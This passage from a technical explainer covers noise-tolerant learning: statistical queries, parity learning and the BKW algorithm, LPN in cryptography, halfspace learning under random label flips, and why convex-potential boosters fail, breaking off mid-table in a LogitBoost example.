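Suppose the algorithm makes M queries with tolerance τ. For each query, the learner can estimate the average of f(x) to within τ/2 and the noisy average of g(x)y to within τ(1 − 2η)/2. Division by 1 − 2η enlarges the latter error to τ/2, so the total error is at most τ. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all the estimates are this accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if each query uses

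2 ln(4M/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. An SQ algorithm may choose later queries in light of earlier answers, and a fresh sample for each query keeps the estimates valid when it does. The total is then of order

M ln(M/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²).

If all the queries come from a finite list that the learner knows in advance, one sample can be used to answer all of them. The factor M then drops out, leaving only the logarithm of the list's length. The dependence on the noise rate is 1/(1 − 2η)², the same as for ERM.

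### When the noise rate is unknown

The correction divides by 1 − 2η, so unlike ERM it needs a value for η. A learner that uses η′ instead scales the label-dependent average by (1 − 2η)/(1 − 2η′). That average is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so if the factor is within τ/2 of 1, the extra error is at most τ/4. Slightly more precise estimates offset this error.

Given an upper bound η_b below 1/2 on the noise rate, the learner can therefore list guesses for the rate that are sure to include one close enough. In Chan's version, the list has about (1/τ) ln(1/(1 − 2η_b)) guesses, or 81 for τ = 0.02 and η_b = 0.4. The learner runs the whole SQ algorithm once for each guess. It can reuse any noisy average it has already estimated, because those averages do not depend on the guess.

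This produces up to 81 classifiers, most of them built on wrong values of η. The learner tests them on new noisy examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. As the previous section showed, RCN preserves the ranking of classifiers by error, so with enough test examples the chosen classifier's clean error is close to the lowest on the list. This step is a form of ERM, but it takes little computation with only 81 candidates. Kearns adds that a technique due to Laird removes the need for η_b.

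### A conjunction learned by queries

To learn a monotone conjunction, the learner needs only one query per feature, for the probability that an input lacks the feature and has a positive label. If the true rule requires the feature, this probability is zero without label noise, because every input that lacks the feature is negative. The learner keeps only the features whose query answers are at most τ.

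This keeps every required feature, so the resulting rule never accepts a negative input. It rejects a positive input only if the input lacks an unneeded feature that the learner kept. For each such feature the true probability is at most 2τ, so with n features the error is at most 2nτ, which equals ε when τ = ε/(2n). The algorithm in Kearns and Vazirani's chapter also allows negated features and makes a second query to identify features that are almost always present.

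Suppose η = 0.2 and the true rule requires x₁ but not x₂ or x₃. The table gives each event's probability over all inputs.

| Feature | Required? | Input lacks it | Lacks it, true label positive | Lacks it, noisy label positive | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| x₂ | no | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.10 |
| x₃ | no | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.06 |

For x₂, the query function is 1 when the input lacks x₂ and the label is positive, so f(x) and g(x) are both 1/2 on inputs without x₂ and 0 on all others. Half of the inputs lack x₂, so the average of f(x) is 0.25. Of all inputs, 0.16 lack x₂ and have a positive noisy label, and 0.34 lack x₂ and have a negative one, so the noisy average of g(x)y is (0.16 − 0.34)/2 = −0.09. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.15, and the corrected answer is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, the same as in the clean data.

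The uncorrected frequencies are higher for x₁, which the learner should keep, than for x₃, which it should drop, so no cut-off applied to them gives the right rule. The correction fixes the order but magnifies sampling error. If the sample shows 0.163 instead of 0.160 for x₂, the corrected frequency becomes 0.105, and the error grows from 0.003 to 0.005.

Learning this way takes little computation but a lot of data. With 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, τ is 0.00125 and the formula above gives about 26 million examples, though the same examples can be used for every query. The ERM theorem required only 39,000 at the same noise rate. With 100 features, the query learner needs about 800 million examples but still computes only 100 averages, whereas checking every conjunction is no longer feasible. These are worst-case guarantees, and more careful algorithms can do better. If the rule requires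 only k of the n features, Kearns's SQ version of Haussler's algorithm needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with n. However, that number also grows as k³, compared with k in Haussler's clean-label bound, and as 1/ε⁴.

### Which algorithms have statistical query versions

Kearns found SQ versions of nearly all the efficient PAC algorithms known at the time, including many with no known noise-tolerant version. Some needed almost no change, but others, such as the rectangle learner, needed redesigning. The SQ rectangle learner uses unlabelled inputs to cut each axis into short intervals of roughly equal probability. It then moves inwards from both ends until it reaches an interval where the share of positive labels is clearly above zero, and places the sides of the rectangle there.

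A simple SQ algorithm learns halfspaces through the origin when the inputs are equally likely to point in every direction. The probability that two such halfspaces disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. The learner picks as many linearly independent directions as there are features, queries the error of the halfspace for each direction, and converts the answers into angles that locate the true weight vector. If a halfspace disagrees with 35% of the noisy labels at η = 0.2, its clean error is (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.25, so its weight vector is 45 degrees from the true one.

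The list of methods with SQ versions has since grown far beyond PAC learning. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) includes gradient descent, support vector machines, expectation-maximisation, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and naive Bayes. The few techniques it lists without SQ versions include variants of Gaussian elimination and hashing. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) reports that virtually all the noise-tolerant learning algorithms found since Kearns introduced the model come from SQ algorithms.

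An algorithm that has an SQ version may still not tolerate noise in its ordinary form. Gradient descent fits the SQ model because each step uses the average of a function of x and y, the gradient of the loss. Kearns's theorem covers a learner that corrects this average at every step, but it gives no guarantee for standard gradient descent run directly on flipped labels. A later section describes loss functions with the same correction built in.

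### Why the noise has to be uniform

The correction works because the noise scales every label's expected contribution to the average by the same factor, 1 − 2η. If the flip probability is a function η(x) of the input, the noisy average of g(x)y is the clean average of (1 − 2η(x))g(x)y, and in general dividing by a single constant does not recover the clean average of g(x)y. Suppose labels flip at rate 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.4 on the other half, and the two halves contribute +0.1 and −0.2 to the clean average, which is therefore −0.1. The noisy contributions are +0.08 and −0.04, so the noisy average is +0.04, which has the wrong sign.

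If each example came with its own flip probability, the learner could divide each term by its own 1 − 2η(x) before averaging. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020) study this setting in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* and prove that every class with an efficient SQ algorithm remains efficiently learnable, even if a small part of the inputs has flip probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2. They interpret this to mean that not knowing where the noise falls is a greater difficulty than the noise itself. They consider the result mostly theoretical, but suggest that disagreement among several experts could be used to estimate flip rates in practice.

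The noise rate may change over time, however, as long as it does not depend on the input. Kearns considered an adversary who fixes a separate flip probability for each position in the sample before the examples are drawn, with an average of at most η. This can model a machine that usually works perfectly but sometimes malfunctions and mislabels a long run of examples. The learner can handle such noise by shuffling the sample. If r of the m labels are wrong, shuffling spreads the errors evenly, and the result looks like RCN at rate r/m, except that the number of errors is always exactly r. Independent flips at rate r/m would produce exactly r errors with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in m, so an algorithm that almost never fails under RCN can't fail often on the shuffled sample.

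### Which propositional formulas are learnable this way

ten Cate (2026), in *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*, works out how far statistical queries reach in one large family of problems. Fix a finite set of logical connectives, such as "and" and "not", and consider all the formulas that use only those. Each set gives a class of rules, and ten Cate classifies every possible set.

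| Available connectives | Clean examples | Statistical queries | RCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "and", only "or", or only "not" | efficient | efficient | efficient |
| Only exclusive or | efficient | not efficient | open |
| Any richer set | not efficient | not efficient | not efficient |

Each set may also include the constants "true" and "false". "Richer" refers to what the connectives can express together, so a single connective that can simulate both "and" and "or" belongs in the last row. The results in that row assume that at least one of three standard cryptographic problems, including inverting RSA encryption, is hard.

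The conjunction learner handles "and", and a symmetric version of it handles "or". With only "not", there are at most 2n + 2 different rules, so the learner can query the error of each one. Formulas in the last row are hard to learn even when no labels are flipped.

The same paper shows that minimising disagreements is much harder. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that, whenever some conjunction fits a sample almost perfectly, it will find one that does even slightly better than random guessing on that sample. This strengthens Angluin and Laird's NP-completeness result. Both results concern arbitrary samples, so they do not conflict with the first row of the table.

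Parity functions, the formulas built from exclusive or, are the only case in which the failure of statistical queries (SQ) leaves open whether efficient learning is possible under RCN. An efficient SQ algorithm is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary. Reyzin gives the artificial example of parity functions restricted to a small block of the features. No efficient SQ algorithm exists for these functions, but an algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman learns them efficiently from noisy examples.

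## Which learning problems become computationally hard when labels are flipped?

### Parity functions with clean labels

In ten Cate's classification, parity functions are the only family for which efficient learning under RCN is an open question. A parity function looks at certain chosen bits of the input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. (The outputs 0 and 1 take the place of the labels +1 and −1 here.) If the vector c has a 1 for each chosen bit and a 0 for every other bit, the function is

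c·x = c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only the remainder after division by 2 counts, so 1 + 1 = 0. In the standard version of the problem, every string of n bits is equally likely as an input, and the learner has to find c.

With clean labels this is easy, because each example is a linear equation in the unknown bits of c. The learner can use Gaussian elimination, which adds equations until each one contains a single unknown. Suppose n = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Adding the first and third gives 001 with label 1, so c₃ = 1. Adding the second and third gives 100 with label 1, so c₁ = 1. The first example then gives c₂ = 0, so c = 101. In general the learner needs n independent equations. A few more than n random examples almost always contain them, and the number of steps grows roughly as n³.

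If noise flips the third label to 1, the same steps give 010, which fits all three noisy labels but is wrong in every bit. Even one wrong bit in c would make the learner's predictions no better than random guessing, because two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs.

### How adding equations weakens the signal

The sum of two noisy labels is correct if neither label flipped or if both did. At η = 0.1 this has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 for a single label. For longer sums, the shrinkage factors multiply, just as they do when one label passes through several rounds of noise. A sum of k labels therefore has a factor of (1 − 2η)^k and is correct with probability

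1/2 + (1 − 2η)^k / 2.

| Equations added (k) | (1 − 2η)^k at η = 0.1 | Probability that the sum is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.554 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.500007 |

Gaussian elimination typically adds about half of its n equations to isolate one unknown. With 100 bits, each sum combines about 50 equations, and the learner would need roughly 1/0.000014², or five billion, independent sums to tell which value of the unknown they give more often. With 1,000 bits, it would need about 10⁹⁷.

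The learner has enough information to identify the correct parity function c, because every wrong one has a clean error of exactly 1/2. Putting ε = 1/2 and |H| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ into the direct-comparison formula for ERM shows that about 3,500 noisy examples are enough to identify c among all parity functions on 1,000 bits, at η = 0.1 and with 95% confidence. The difficulty is computational, since ERM would have to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions.

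A simple alternative is to draw n examples, assume that none of their labels flipped, solve for c and test the result on fresh examples, repeating until a result passes. Each attempt succeeds with probability about (1 − η)^n, so the number of attempts grows like e^(ηn). This is about n when η is as low as (ln n)/n, but exponential in n when η is constant.

### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method, now known as the BKW algorithm, and published it in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. It collects far more examples than it needs to determine c, so that it can isolate an unknown with a much shorter sum. Divide the n bits into a blocks of b bits each. The algorithm then works as follows:

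1. Draw a·2^b noisy examples.
2. Sort them into groups that have the same last block. There are at most 2^b groups.
3. In each group, pick one example at random, add it to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero.
4. Do the same for the second-to-last block, and so on, until only the first block can contain a 1.
5. Look for the input 100…0 among the results. Its label is a vote on the value of c₁.
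6. Repeat with new examples and take the majority vote. Then shift the bits around to find c₂, c₃ and the rest.

Each round removes at most 2^b examples, so at least 2^b remain after a − 1 rounds. The remaining inputs can take only 2^b values, and the one the algorithm needs appears with a probability of about 63%. Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum, so the final sums contain 2^(a−1) of them. The algorithm chooses which examples to add without using their labels, so the flips remain independent and the formula for k equations applies.

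For example, if 40 bits are split into four blocks of ten, the algorithm starts with 4,096 examples and ends with at least 1,024, each the sum of eight originals. At η = 0.1, each vote is correct 58.4% of the time. Gaussian elimination would add about 20 equations for each vote, so its votes would be correct only 50.6% of the time.

Longer blocks make the sorting more expensive, while more blocks make the votes less reliable. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman balance the two by choosing a = ½ log₂ n and b = 2n/log₂ n. A sum then contains about √n/2 examples, so the number of votes is exponential only in √n, and the 2^b examples for sorting dominate the cost. The total, in both time and examples, is 2^O(n/log n) for any constant noise rate. For 1,000 bits this choice gives five blocks of 200 bits, and the three methods compare roughly as follows at η = 0.25:

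| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Check every parity function | 10³⁰¹ functions |
| Gamble on 1,000 correct labels | 10¹²⁵ attempts |
| BKW | 10⁷² examples |

None of these is feasible, but the exponent for BKW grows more slowly than n. A later variant needs only n^(1+γ) examples, for any constant γ > 0, though its running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n). *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) points out that BKW can also solve parity learning with adversarial label noise in subexponential time when the inputs are uniform, because a known reduction turns this problem into parity learning with RCN.

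### Why statistical queries cannot find a parity

An SQ algorithm fails on parity functions even though its queries concern clean labels. As the previous section showed, only the average of g(x)y in a query depends on the labels, and |g(x)| is at most 1/2. With uniform inputs and labels of ±1, different parity functions are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with g add up to at most the average of g(x)², which is at most 1/4. At most 1/(4τ²) parity functions can therefore have a correlation with g larger than the tolerance τ. For every other parity function, zero is a valid answer for the average of g(x)y. With 100 bits and τ = 0.001, that answer rules out at most 250,000 of about 10³⁰ candidates.

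The same count explains the previous section's example of parity functions restricted to a small block of the features. If c involves only the first k = log n · log log n of the n bits, there are n^(log log n) candidates, which is more than any polynomial in n and too many for an efficient SQ algorithm. But BKW's running time of 2^O(k/log k) is polynomial in n for any fixed noise rate, although it grows faster than polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η).

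BKW succeeds because it can search the sample for groups of examples that add up to the input it wants. Combining several examples is not enough by itself. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove that allowing queries about groups of up to O(log n) random examples, instead of one example at a time, does not enlarge the set of classes that an SQ algorithm can learn slightly better than by guessing. BKW's sums for these short parities are no longer than that, but a random group almost never adds up to the wanted input, so the useful groups change an average over all groups by less than the query's tolerance.

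### Learning parity with noise in cryptography

Cryptographers call the problem learning parity with noise (LPN) and use its difficulty to hide information. In a simple scheme, two people share the secret c. To send one bit, the sender draws a random x, flips the value of c·x with probability η, adds the message bit and transmits the sum with x. The recipient subtracts c·x and recovers the message bit with probability 1 − η. Repeating this a few times with new values of x removes most of the uncertainty. An eavesdropper who cannot solve LPN cannot feasibly distinguish the transmitted sums from random bits.

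The same problem appears in coding theory as decoding a random linear code, where c is the message and the flips are transmission errors. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) describes LPN as critical to the security of HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The best classical attacks take exponential time at the sizes that matter in practice. Shiu considers whether a quantum computer could use one set of noisy equations to generate more, then use the larger set to eliminate unknowns one at a time. The proposal is exploratory and relies partly on heuristic estimates.

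*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) summarises the best running times for standard LPN as 2^Θ(n/log n) when η is at least of order 1/log n, and e^Θ(ηn) when η is much lower. Cryptographers conjecture that the problem remains hard even at η of order (log² n)/n, which is only slightly above the rate at which the gambling method becomes efficient.

The exponential time hypothesis was that 3SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, takes time exponential in n in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in papers that *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) dates to 17 and 26 October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes returning to an older, weaker hypothesis, which only rules out algorithms for 3SAT that take time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for some constant ε > 0. Both hypotheses concern the worst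 case of 3SAT, whereas LPN concerns random equations and has had a subexponential algorithm since BKW.

The second result is closer to LPN. Learning with errors (LWE) also involves solving noisy linear equations, but the arithmetic is modulo a larger number and the errors are small shifts instead of flips. On 30 November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) reported that an AI system at Anthropic had discovered a quantum algorithm for two structured versions of LWE, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, that runs in only slightly more than polynomial time. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that three independent researchers confirmed the attack. According to Aaronson, LWE without this structure apparently remains unbroken. No comparable attack on LPN was known by early December, so the main problem still appears to be open.

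### Sparse and low-noise versions

Researchers made more progress in 2026 on a version called sparse LPN or noisy k-XOR, in which every input has exactly k ones, for some small k. Each example then gives an equation with only k unknowns, and the learner can use this extra structure. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) surveys which combinations of sample size and noise rate allow detection in time n^O(k). Detection means deciding whether the labels come from a noisy parity function or from coin tosses. Recovering c takes at most about n times as many examples as detection.

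All the algorithms in the survey look for a short cycle, a set of examples whose inputs add up to zero. The clean labels of such a set also add up to zero, whatever c is. If the set has far fewer than 1/η members, probably none of its labels flipped, so the noisy labels add up to zero as well. If the labels were coin tosses, they would add up to zero only half the time. The learner can therefore check this sum without knowing c, as long as it can find cycles.

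How hard it is to find cycles depends on the amount of data. With more than n examples, Gaussian elimination always finds a cycle, but it may contain up to n + 1 examples, so it is useful only when the noise rate is below about 1/n. With n^(k/2) examples, two inputs are likely to be identical, by the birthday paradox. They form a cycle of length two, which works at much higher noise rates.

Between these extremes, let the noise rate be n^(−α) with α between 0 and 1. One method from 2024 keeps only the examples whose 1s all fall among the first n^α bits and applies Gaussian elimination to them. It needs slightly more than n^(α + k(1−α)) examples, because most examples have a 1 outside that block and are discarded. Bangachev instead keeps examples with exactly two 1s outside the block and treats each as a link between two points in a network. Cycles in a network are easy to find, and adding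 up the examples around a cycle cancels every 1 outside the block. Gaussian elimination then solves the equations that remain inside the block. This lowers the requirement to slightly more than n^(α + (k−1)(1−α)) examples. The idea extends a 2009 method by Noga Alon and Uriel Feige for k = 3, a connection that Bangachev credits AI with finding.

For k = 5 and a noise rate of n^(−0.8), the number of examples required falls from n^1.8 to n^1.6. The method based on identical inputs needs n^2.5. About n^1.3 examples already contain short enough cycles, but nobody knows how to find them quickly.

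Mao studied the opposite case, where the noise rate is close to 1/2. For constant k ≥ 3, a new algorithm recovers c in time n^(D+O(1)) from about

n^(k/2) / (D^(k/2−1)(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where D is a parameter that trades time for data. The previous best recovery algorithm had a term that grew as 1/(1 − 2η)¹¹. The new exponent of 2 is the best possible, by the same information argument as in ordinary RCN learning.

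A third result concerns refutation, where the algorithm must certify that no parity function fits the labels much better than chance. This is harder than finding c, because failing to find a good function doesn't prove that none exists. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the first subexponential refutation algorithm for LPN by extending BKW. The algorithm works even if the inputs are arbitrary and only the labels are random.

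### Learning halfspaces from flipped labels

Halfspaces are also hard for ERM, but unlike parity functions they have efficient learners under RCN. The classical starting point is Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 Perceptron algorithm, which keeps a weight vector w and adds yx to it whenever w misclassifies an example (x, y). Suppose every input and the true weight vector w\* have Euclidean length 1, and every input is at least γ from the true boundary, so that |w\*·x| ≥ γ. (The earlier definition of the margin instead divided by the sum of the absolute weights.) On clean data the Perceptron then makes at most about 1/γ² mistakes. With flipped labels it never converges, because even a perfect w disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and each disagreement moves w away from that solution.

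Tom Bylander showed in 1994 how to adapt the Perceptron to RCN. In 1997 Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala observed that the Perceptron has an SQ version, which is noise-tolerant by Kearns's theorem. Edith Cohen published closely related work the same year. Both 1997 results hold for every input distribution and do not need a margin.

Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, give an especially simple algorithm. In each step it moves w in the direction

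½[y − (1 − 2η) sign(w·x)] x,

averaged over the sample, and shortens w if its length exceeds 1. If w agrees with a label, that example pulls w towards the label with a strength of η. If w disagrees, the strength is 1 − η.

At η = 0.2 the strengths are 0.2 and 0.8. On an input that w classifies correctly, 80% of the labels match w's prediction and pull with strength 0.2, while the 20% that don't match pull the other way with strength 0.8. Each group contributes 0.16, so the two cancel on average. On an input that w gets wrong, the correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the flipped ones contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The net pull is 0.6 in the correct direction, which equals the shrinkage factor 1 − 2η.

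The margin turns this into a guarantee. Averaged over the flips, the component of the pull along the line from w to w\* is

(1 − 2η)(|w·x| + |w\*·x|)

for every input on which w and w\* disagree, and zero for all others. Since |w\*·x| is at least γ, frequent disagreement means steady progress towards w\*. That cannot continue for long, because both vectors have length at most 1, and so some w along the way must rarely disagree with w\*. The algorithm tests all the vectors it has produced on new noisy examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements.

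To find how many examples this needs, let ε now be the amount by which the noisy error may exceed η, which corresponds to a clean error of ε/(1 − 2η). With N examples, the flips do not cancel exactly and leave a random pull of about √(η(1 − η)/N). This must be small compared with the useful pull, which is about γε when the error is near its target. Solving for N gives a sample size of order η/(γ²ε²), plus a smaller term needed even without noise. If η is no larger than about ε, the noise term is small enough for the algorithm to match the best possible sample size for clean data.

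### The gap between data and computation

At a constant noise rate, about 1/(γ²ε) examples contain enough information to learn a halfspace with margin γ. Clean labels require about the same number, and the Perceptron learns efficiently from that many. Under RCN, every efficient algorithm known to Diakonikolas and colleagues needed a number of examples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε², rather than 1/ε. Their own algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, down from the earlier 1/(γ⁴ε²). Kontonis and colleagues independently proved a similar bound in the same year using a different method.

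Provably, no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm can remove the extra factor of 1/ε when ε is small. At η = 1/3, any SQ learner must either make a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial in 1/γ or make at least one query with a tolerance of about εγ^(1/4). Estimating an average to that tolerance takes about 1/(γ^½ε²) examples.

| | Examples, up to constants and logarithms | γ = 0.1, ε = 0.001 |
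|---|---|---|
| Enough with unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 100,000 |
| Simple efficient algorithm | 1/(γ²ε²) | 100 million |
| Lower bound for efficient SQ learners | 1/(γ^½ε²) | 3.2 million |

The lower bound exceeds the value in the first row only if ε is below about γ^(3/2), which is 0.03 in this example. For larger ε, it does not establish a gap.

In the proof's hard examples, each input consists of d random signs, with d of order 1/γ, and the true halfspace is positive on only a small fraction of inputs, of order ε. Its weight vector v is also a pattern of signs, which the learner has to find because always answering −1 misses all the positive inputs. Very many possible choices of v are nearly orthogonal to each other, and a query that would detect one gives almost no information about the rest. The resulting noisy distributions have pairwise correlations of only about ε²/√d. A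 query needs precision of roughly the square root of this, ε/d^(1/4), which is the εγ^(1/4) in the theorem.

A learner with unlimited time can manage with fewer examples by comparing candidate patterns in pairs, as in the sharper analysis of ERM, because then only flips on inputs where the two patterns differ matter. An efficient learner cannot go through all the patterns. If it instead estimates averages over the whole sample, it needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to detect an effect of size ε when a third of the labels are wrong.

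### What a lower bound for a restricted class of algorithms is worth

An SQ lower bound is an unconditional theorem about algorithms that learn only through approximate averages, so it does not prove that every fast algorithm fails. Even within the SQ model, converting the bound into a number of examples is informal, because a query's answer may have any error within the tolerance, including the most misleading one, whereas the errors in a real sample are random.

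Diakonikolas and colleagues also derive a bound for low-degree polynomial tests. Such a test evaluates a polynomial of degree at most D on the data and checks whether the value is much larger than is typical for random labels. The low-degree heuristic is the conjecture that if no such polynomial works, no algorithm running in time roughly n^D does either. It has a good record of predicting where known algorithms fail, and Mao uses it to argue that the new algorithm for sparse LPN is nearly optimal.

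SQ and low-degree lower bounds both wrongly predict that parity functions are hard to learn from clean labels. Gaussian elimination solves this problem, but it is neither an SQ algorithm nor a low-degree polynomial. The low-degree method also fails for sparse LPN with fewer than n^(k/2) examples. It predicts hardness at every noise rate, but the algorithms in Bangachev's survey succeed when the noise is low enough. Bangachev calls low-degree bounds meaningless in this setting and lists finding a better prediction, one that depends on the noise rate, as an open problem.

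The lower bounds for halfspaces are probably more reliable. They use a noise rate of 1/3, at which plain elimination fails, and the learner has no exact equations to add when the target is a halfspace. Still, Mao notes that the low-degree heuristic has counterexamples even in some noisy problems, so a faster algorithm of a different kind remains possible.

### Halfspaces with Gaussian inputs

A gap between data and computation can also arise when the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, assume that the d features are independent standard Gaussians, with no margin. With unlimited computation, about d/ε examples are enough at a constant noise rate. What efficient algorithms need depends on p, the share of inputs with the rarer clean label. The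 new algorithm uses about

d/ε + d/max(p, ε)²

examples, while any efficient SQ algorithm needs at least about √d/max(p, ε)².

If the boundary passes through the origin, the two labels are equally common and p = 1/2. The second term in the algorithm's bound is negligible, and there is no gap. Earlier algorithms already achieved a sample bound of d/ε in this case. The second term exceeds the first once p falls below about √ε. With d = 100, ε = 0.001 and p = 0.005, about 100,000 examples suffice in principle, the SQ bound is about 400,000, and the algorithm uses about 4 million, all up to constants and logarithmic factors.

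The algorithm needs the extra examples at the start, when it roughly estimates the boundary by averaging yx over the sample. This average points along the true weight vector, but when one label is rare, it is very short and sampling error easily hides it, so finding the direction takes about d/p² examples. After that, the algorithm uses only inputs in a narrow band near its current boundary. Its current classifier is wrong on a constant fraction of these inputs, so the flips obscure much less of the signal, and about d/ε examples are enough to finish.

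This second paper appeared less than three weeks after the one on margins. Diakonikolas and colleagues believe that adapting its construction would raise the SQ lower bound for margin halfspaces from 1/(γ^½ε²) to 1/(γε²). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound would rise from 3.2 million examples to 10 million, still a factor of ten below what their simple algorithm uses.

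## Why do AdaBoost and other convex-loss boosters fail under random classification noise?

### Boosting as descent on a potential function

Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces from flipped labels, but boosting, a very popular way to build a linear classifier, has no such guarantee. A booster starts with base classifiers h₁, …, h_n, which may each be only slightly better than guessing, and learns how much weight α_i to give each one in a vote. Its score for an input x is

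F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_n h_n(x),

and its answer is the sign of the score. The result is a halfspace whose features are the outputs of the base classifiers. The product yF(x) is the margin before normalisation, and its size measures how one-sided the vote was.

Finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is intractable in general, so many boosters instead minimise the average of φ(yF(x)), where φ is a convex potential function. Such a function is convex and never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as its input grows. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, uses φ(z) = e^(−z). LogitBoost uses ln(1 + e^(−z)), and MadaBoost uses 1 − z up to zero and e^(−z) beyond it.

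The booster starts with all weights at zero. In each round it:

1. works out, for every base classifier, how steeply the average potential would fall as that classifier's weight increased;
2. picks the classifier with the steepest fall;
3. sets that classifier's weight to the value that minimises the average potential, leaving the other weights alone.

This is coordinate descent, because each round changes the weight of only one base classifier. The steepness in step 1 is the average of y h_i(x) multiplied by −φ′(yF(x)), so −φ′ determines how much each example counts. In AdaBoost an example counts for e^(−yF(x)). *AdaBoost is Consistent* (Bartlett and Traskin, 2007) gives a step size of ½ ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.69, when the chosen base classifier answers ±1 and has a weighted error of 20%. This step doubles the importance of every example the classifier got wrong and halves that of the others.

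This reweighting can give examples with flipped labels very large weights. If the vote is confidently right about an input but noise flips the label, yF(x) might be −5, and AdaBoost gives the example a weight of e⁵, or about 148. LogitBoost gives the same example a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), just under 1, and never gives any example a weight above 1. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) uses this difference to explain why LogitBoost handles noise better than AdaBoost.

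### What Long and Servedio proved

Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, showed that no potential of this kind removes it. Long and Servedio (2010) extended the result in a journal article with the same title. Their main theorem is:

For every convex potential function φ and every noise rate η between 0 and 1/2, there are a margin γ > 0 and a set of four examples such that

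- some weighted vote of two base classifiers gets all four examples right with margin γ, but
- the booster for φ, trained on the η-RCN corrupted version of those examples, gets two of the four wrong.

The booster trains on the exact corrupted distribution, so its failure isn't caused by too little data. Each base classifier returns one of the input's two coordinates, a number between −1 and 1, instead of a yes or no.

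The theorem establishes only that no convex potential booster works on every separable data set under random classification noise. Its examples depend on φ and η, so it does not provide a single data set on which every booster fails at every noise rate, and it does not imply that boosters fail on typical data. Later papers often cite it more loosely. *What killed the Convex Booster?*, a 2022 paper that disputes whether convexity causes the failure, collects such citations, including a blanket statement that boosters of this kind do not work when labels are flipped at random.

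Long and Servedio also caution that some published boosters choose their steps slightly differently from the procedure above, so the theorem may not apply to them as stated, but they expect these boosters to be just as vulnerable.

### The four examples

All four examples have the label +1:

- (1, 0), the "large margin" example;
- (γ, −γ), which appears twice, the "penalizers";
- (γ, 5γ), the "puller".

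Giving every example the label +1 is only a convenience. The potential depends on y times the score, so replacing an example (x, +1) with (−x, −1) leaves it unchanged. The vote also has no constant term, so the booster cannot simply output +1 regardless of x.

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly, with scores of 1 for the large margin example and γ for the other three. With weights (α₁, α₂), each penalizer's score is γ(α₁ − α₂), so the booster misclassifies both penalizers whenever α₂ exceeds α₁.

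After the flips, a fraction η of the copies of (1, 0) have the label −1. As α₁ grows, these copies add more and more to the potential, which keeps α₁ small. The other three examples are so close to the origin that a small α₁ gives them scores near zero, where the potential still falls steeply. The booster can therefore reduce the potential further only by changing α₂. Raising α₂ by one unit adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts γ from each of the two penalizers' scores, for a net gain of 3γ. The booster raises α₂ until increasing the puller's score further would barely reduce the potential, and by then the penalizers may be misclassified.

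### A worked case

Take the LogitBoost potential, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. An input with score s has the label +1 with probability 0.9, so its average loss is

0.9 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^s).

The slope of this expression is σ(s) − 0.9, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability of +1 that the score represents. The loss is lowest at s = ln 9, or about 2.2, where that probability is 0.9. The example pulls its score up with strength 0.9 − σ(s) until the score reaches this point, after which the strength is negative and the example pulls its score down.

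At a minimum, the pulls must balance along both axes. Solving the two equations numerically gives α₁ ≈ 2.32 and α₂ ≈ 18.78.

| Example | Copies | Score | σ(score) | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.32 | 0.911 | −0.0106 |
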